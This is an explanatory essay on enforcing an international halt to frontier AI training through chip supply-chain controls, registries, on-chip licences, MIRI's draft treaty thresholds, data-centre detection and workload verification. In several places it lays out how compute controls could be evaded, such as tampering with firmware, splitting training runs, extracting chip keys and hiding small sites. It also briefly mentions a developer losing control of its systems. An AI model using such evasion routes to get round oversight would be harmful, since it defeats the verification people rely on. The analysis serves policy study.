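The controls would begin with goods essential to a chip factory, such as EUV machines, design software, very pure gases and equipment for stacking memory. Suppliers would declare every transfer of these goods, and inspectors would compare the declarations with what they found in the factories. The aim would be to prevent anyone from equipping a secret factory. American companies already trace tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold through their supply chains similarly, under a law on minerals that fund armed conflict.

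Factories would report how many advanced chips they made and who bought them. Each chip would have a cryptographic identifier, and a registry would record its owner, location and declared use. If a chip registered to a laboratory in one country began reporting from another, the registry would flag it. Cloud companies would check large customers much as Egan and Heim proposed. Governments would also set production quotas, like those the US Drug Enforcement Administration sets each year for controlled drugs.

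A regulator could halt training by refusing to renew licences built into the chips. Under "offline licensing", each licence would allow a chip a set number of operations, after which the chip would stop or slow down sharply. The owner would then need a new licence, which could arrive on a physical device if the chip had no internet connection. Intel already sells a version of this idea, charging customers to switch on extra features of a processor they own.

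Al Ramiah and colleagues think a version in firmware, the basic software that runs a chip, could be ready within a year. A well-funded owner might be able to tamper with it. A tougher version would seal each chip in a protective case with a second processor that monitors it, but this design needs several years of research. A developer might also get around a limit on each chip by dividing a large training run into many small jobs.

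Belfield proposes a milder use of the same suppliers. Under his "Secure Chips Agreement", a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. Training would continue under supervision, and access to chips would give countries a reason to accept that supervision, though a weaker one for countries that can make their own.

### The draft agreement and its thresholds

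The strictest detailed plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation in Berkeley. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes preventing anyone from building AI much smarter than people at every intellectual task until researchers know how to control it. The United States and China would lead the coalition enforcing the agreement.

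The proposal would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Nobody could keep chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s fill two ordinary AI servers and cost about $500,000 in 2025. Existing models could stay in use.

Training GPT-4 took about twenty times as much compute as the ban would allow. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

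The limit on unmonitored chips fits these thresholds reasonably well. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s perform 6.4 × 10^15 operations a second:

10^22 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 1.6 million seconds, or 18 days

10^24 ÷ (6.4 × 10^15) ≈ 156 million seconds, or five years.

The owner of a permitted cluster could avoid the monitoring requirement in less than three weeks, but would need years to break the ban. By comparison, the November 2026 US rule lets a foreign data centre rent 757 H100s to Chinese companies without a licence.

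*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for enforcing or verifying an international agreement, only four of which set thresholds. The other two in the table are *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The table converts their limits on computing speed into numbers of H100s, based on the chip's peak speed for 16-bit operations.

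| Proposal | Training banned above | Training licensed or monitored above | Cluster licensed or monitored above | Cluster banned above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | 10^24 operations | 10^22 operations | 16 H100s | No fixed limit |
| Compute Pause Button | 10^25 operations | Not set | Not set | Not set |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s |
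| *Keep the Future Human* | 10^27 operations | 10^25 operations | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s |

The limits in the proposed bans differ by up to a factor of a thousand, which shows that even people who want a halt disagree widely about what size of model is dangerous.

MIRI's proposed agreement might last for decades. Scher and colleagues say that a 10 per cent chance of human extinction would justify it, and cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10 per cent or more. The survey shows that the worry is common in the field, but not how likely the outcome is. Someone who thinks the chance is one in ten thousand will probably find the plan's restrictions far too heavy. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will for the agreement, and suggest starting with measures to share information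 and build trust.

### Should governments keep the supply chain concentrated?

Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the draft agreement, thinks governments may lose the ability to impose a halt before they decide whether they want one. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) describes 15 developments that could make a halt harder or impossible. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse, including better algorithms and the release of a dangerous model. The weights of a leading open model take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk drive, so a government could never prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy.

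Barnett wants governments to prepare now because nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late. He recommends, among other things, keeping the chip supply chain concentrated, because new chips are easier to track when they come from a few factories and inspectors have fewer places to visit. He would use export controls to stop chip-making equipment from spreading to more countries, or at least to keep it within countries likely to accept inspections later. He would also restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encourage them to rent from large cloud companies.

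Koopmanschap and Barten add that governments could stop all chip production if tracking failed. That is realistic only while a few factories and memory makers supply the world.

The advice about equipment is more convincing than the advice about small buyers. Inspectors need chip factories to be few and in cooperative countries, but the factories don't all have to be in Taiwan. TSMC's factory in Arizona makes the world's chip supply less vulnerable to a war or earthquake and adds only one more site to inspect.

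Sending small buyers to the cloud would give more business to hyperscalers, some of which compete with AI developers or own shares in them. It would also take away a useful option from a hospital that wanted to keep patient records on its own machines. The aim would be to make a treaty easier to enforce, but that treaty might never exist.

Withholding equipment could also end the concentration that Barnett wants to preserve. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a game-theory model in which very strict export controls encourage the rival country to develop its own technology faster. Part of this happened when Huawei moved to SMIC, although SMIC still lags far behind TSMC.

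### Finding the chips that are already out there

Controls on new production don't cover existing chips. Epoch AI, whose figures Koopmanschap and Barten use, estimates that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and identifies the owners of 15.7 million. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China without naming an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think further research could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million chips unaccounted for.

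The location of chips may be unknown even when their owner is known. Satellites can spot large data centres by their cooling equipment. In one test, software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in satellite images but missed all four smaller ones. Ten megawatts is enough for about 10,000 H100s. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

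Sites too small for satellites to detect are a serious problem for the lower thresholds. A site with 10,000 H100s, just small enough to escape detection, would perform 4 × 10^18 operations a second at the usual 40 per cent efficiency. It would reach MIRI's limit of 10^24 operations in about three days, and 10^25 in about 29 days.

Under the draft agreement, intelligence agencies and police would use sales records, electricity data, informants and surprise inspections as well as satellites to find hidden chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect that, as thresholds drop, this search will fail before the other parts of a halt. They can't rule out a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. But their estimate of the smallest visible site comes from a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller ones.

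### What inspectors would need to verify

Once inspectors have found the chips, they need to make sure nobody moves them. They could start by visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras. Later, they could use a cheaper method based on the speed of light, in which a trusted server sends a coded message to the chip and times the reply. If the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the signal can't have travelled more than 1,200 kilometres in total, so the chip is at most 600 kilometres from the server.

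The owner can delay the reply but can't make it arrive sooner. According to Ansari, a few dozen servers could run the method for less than $1 million over several years. It works only if the reply comes from the right chip. Scher and Thiergart warn that if someone extracted the secret key a chip uses to identify itself, another device could answer in its place.

Inspectors also need to distinguish training from inference, preferably without seeing the developer's code. Classification software works well when customers cooperate, but Ansari found no systematic tests against customers who try to disguise their work. He also found no published false-alarm rates for methods that rely on power use.

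Researchers have begun to study how electrical measurements could reveal undeclared AI training. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) reports that a power meter outside the chip can detect training hidden in a job that the operator has declared as inference. The result applies to synchronous training, in which chips work in step and regularly exchange results. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses recordings of the electric current supplied to an Nvidia H200, including during training episodes hidden among user requests.

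A different approach is to record evidence now and check it later. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system that makes a time-stamped digital fingerprint of all data entering and leaving a data centre. If inspectors later asked what the machines had done, the operator would have to show that its declared work matched the fingerprints. Inspectors could also repeat samples of the work, but Scher and Thiergart think it would be hard to build a data centre for this that rival governments would both trust with their secrets.

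Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about limiting the connections between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could communicate quickly with one another but only slowly with anything outside the group. The outside connection would be fast enough to deliver text to users but too slow for a normal large training run. Al Ramiah and colleagues doubt that this would work for long, because Google DeepMind has shown that large-scale training can be done with about a hundredth of the bandwidth it used to need.

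Ansari reviewed 20 methods for governing AI hardware and rated how close each was to use. "Near-term" means a method needs engineering but no fundamental research. The table covers the methods most relevant to a halt.

| Method | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing records | Show how much computing a customer used | Usable now |
| Physical inspections | Count chips and check sites | Usable now |
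| Workload classification | Distinguish training from other work | Usable now with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
| Power monitoring | Find large computing sites | Usable now; near-term for identifying AI |
| Customer checks | Identify who is renting compute | Near-term |
| Chip registry | Record each chip's owner and movements | Near-term |
| Location from reply times | Show roughly where a chip is | Near-term in software; tamper-resistant hardware needs research |
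| Operation counter on the chip | Measure training compute directly | Needs research |
| Proof of training | Show which training run produced a model | Needs research |
| Off-switch on the chip | Stop a chip whose licence has expired | Needs research |
| Networking limits | Stop chips from forming large clusters | Near-term for data-centre equipment; speculative on chips |
| Joint approval by several parties | Prevent a large run from starting without all their signatures | Speculative |

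The methods that are ready mostly suit a government regulating companies at home, while a treaty between rivals needs methods that still require research. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop governance features on their chips, plus another four years for enough of those chips to enter use. If work had begun when he published in April 2026, the features would become widespread between late 2031 and 2034.

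An agreement could start sooner with cruder methods. Scher and Thiergart argue that inspectors with enough access can make up for missing technology, and that as a last resort they could confirm that the chips were switched off. Switching off the chips would reliably stop training but also shut down the services running on them. How much an early halt would disrupt those services therefore depends largely on whether inspectors can tell them apart from training.

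### Better algorithms make fixed limits weaker

Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Even the lowest figure would soon undermine MIRI's thresholds. After three years, a model that now takes 10^24 operations would take

10^24 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^22 operations.

The permitted cluster of sixteen H100s, which now needs five years to break the ban, could perform that many operations and train an equally capable model in about 67 days. After one year of progress at the highest rate, training would take about a month.

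Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research into better algorithms. They think only thousands or tens of thousands of people can contribute to the work, which makes it possible to interview them and protect whistleblowers. Suppliers would be little help, because a mathematician can work on a more efficient method without buying restricted chips. A government that restricts such research also has to decide which ideas people may study. The thresholds can't last long without those restrictions, so a plan to control chips also requires close supervision of scientists.

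Training over the internet also makes enforcement harder. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters at sites on different continents. One project, INTELLECT-1, exchanged results between sites only once every 38 minutes. These models are much smaller than the leading ones, so they don't show that someone could train a frontier model this way. Training over the internet is more of a threat to an agreement with a low threshold, which would prohibit smaller models.

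### Would China stop?

Critics of halting AI development include the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. A common argument against a halt is that American companies would stop while Chinese ones continued. Scher and colleagues accept much of this argument, and estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. Their figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate of the gap between the two countries' models.

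Foreign suppliers couldn't enforce a halt in China without the Chinese government's help, because Chinese chip production is easily large enough for a developer to exceed the limits in these proposals. A developer with all the Ascend chips that Huawei reportedly planned to make in 2026, using them at 40 per cent efficiency, could perform 10^25 operations in about 14 hours.

The objection is therefore convincing against an American moratorium, such as the federal data-centre bill, but less so against an agreement that China has joined. China might have reasons to join, because a country that is behind has less to lose from a halt. Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's lead as a drawback of their plan. Despite deep mistrust, the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites under the START arms treaties.

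Neither government has agreed to inspections of this kind for AI, and both may keep AI chips at military sites that they don't want foreigners to see. Each would also know that the other could hide a useful number of chips, so a leader who favoured a halt could still refuse to sign for fear that the other side would cheat.

### Who would control the off-switch, and who would pay?

Whoever controls the licences on a chip can switch off machines in other countries. The International Atomic Energy Agency has no such power over nuclear facilities, which it can inspect but can't turn off from abroad. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist, because the United States and a few other producers would hold most of the power. Some researchers propose that important decisions need approval from most or all of a group of governments, but nobody has worked out the details.

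A government could also misuse chip registries and customer records to favour large companies or suppress research it disliked. Scher and colleagues reply that having no agreement is more dangerous, because whoever controlled the first superintelligent AI could gain unrivalled power. They estimate that this might be as few as one to ten people. Their argument is persuasive if such a system is likely soon, but if it isn't, the agreement would create powerful controls now to prevent a distant danger.

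The restrictions would also burden the many chip users who never train a frontier model. A university with three ordinary AI servers would exceed the 16-chip limit and have to keep them in a monitored facility. Production quotas would make chips scarcer for everyone. MIRI would reduce this harm by allowing people to keep using existing AI and by making exceptions for specialised systems such as self-driving cars. Someone would still have to decide which systems qualified, and inspectors would have to monitor the machines that ran them.

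### What supplier duties would add to bills aimed at developers

Two American bills put their main duties on developers instead of suppliers. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause AI systems above 10^25 operations, while the AI Kill Switch Act uses financial tests of $100 million and $500 million. The first bill could affect much smaller companies, because if a training run of 10^26 operations costs $100 million, one of 10^25 operations costs $10 million at the same computing price.

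A cloud company could use its billing records to help enforce the first kind of limit. It would be less able to apply financial tests, because it doesn't know what a customer earns or spends elsewhere.

A developer with a fleet the size of xAI's at the end of 2025 could reach a limit of 10^25 operations in about 11 hours if it used every chip for one run. A supplier that relied on monthly bills to detect violations would often find them long after the model was finished. To enforce such a low limit, the supplier would have to withhold large clusters until a regulator had approved the work, or monitor them continuously.

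A cloud provider could also shut down a model by cutting power to the machines if the developer refused to do so or had lost control of its own systems. California's SB 1047 would have given shutdown duties to both developers and cloud providers. But a provider could stop only the copies in its own data centres, and one copy of the weights elsewhere would be enough to restart the model.

Duties on cloud companies would have little effect on developers that own their chips. Licences on the chips would give a supplier control after a sale, but existing chips would need new firmware, and Scher and colleagues point out that an owner could decline to install it.
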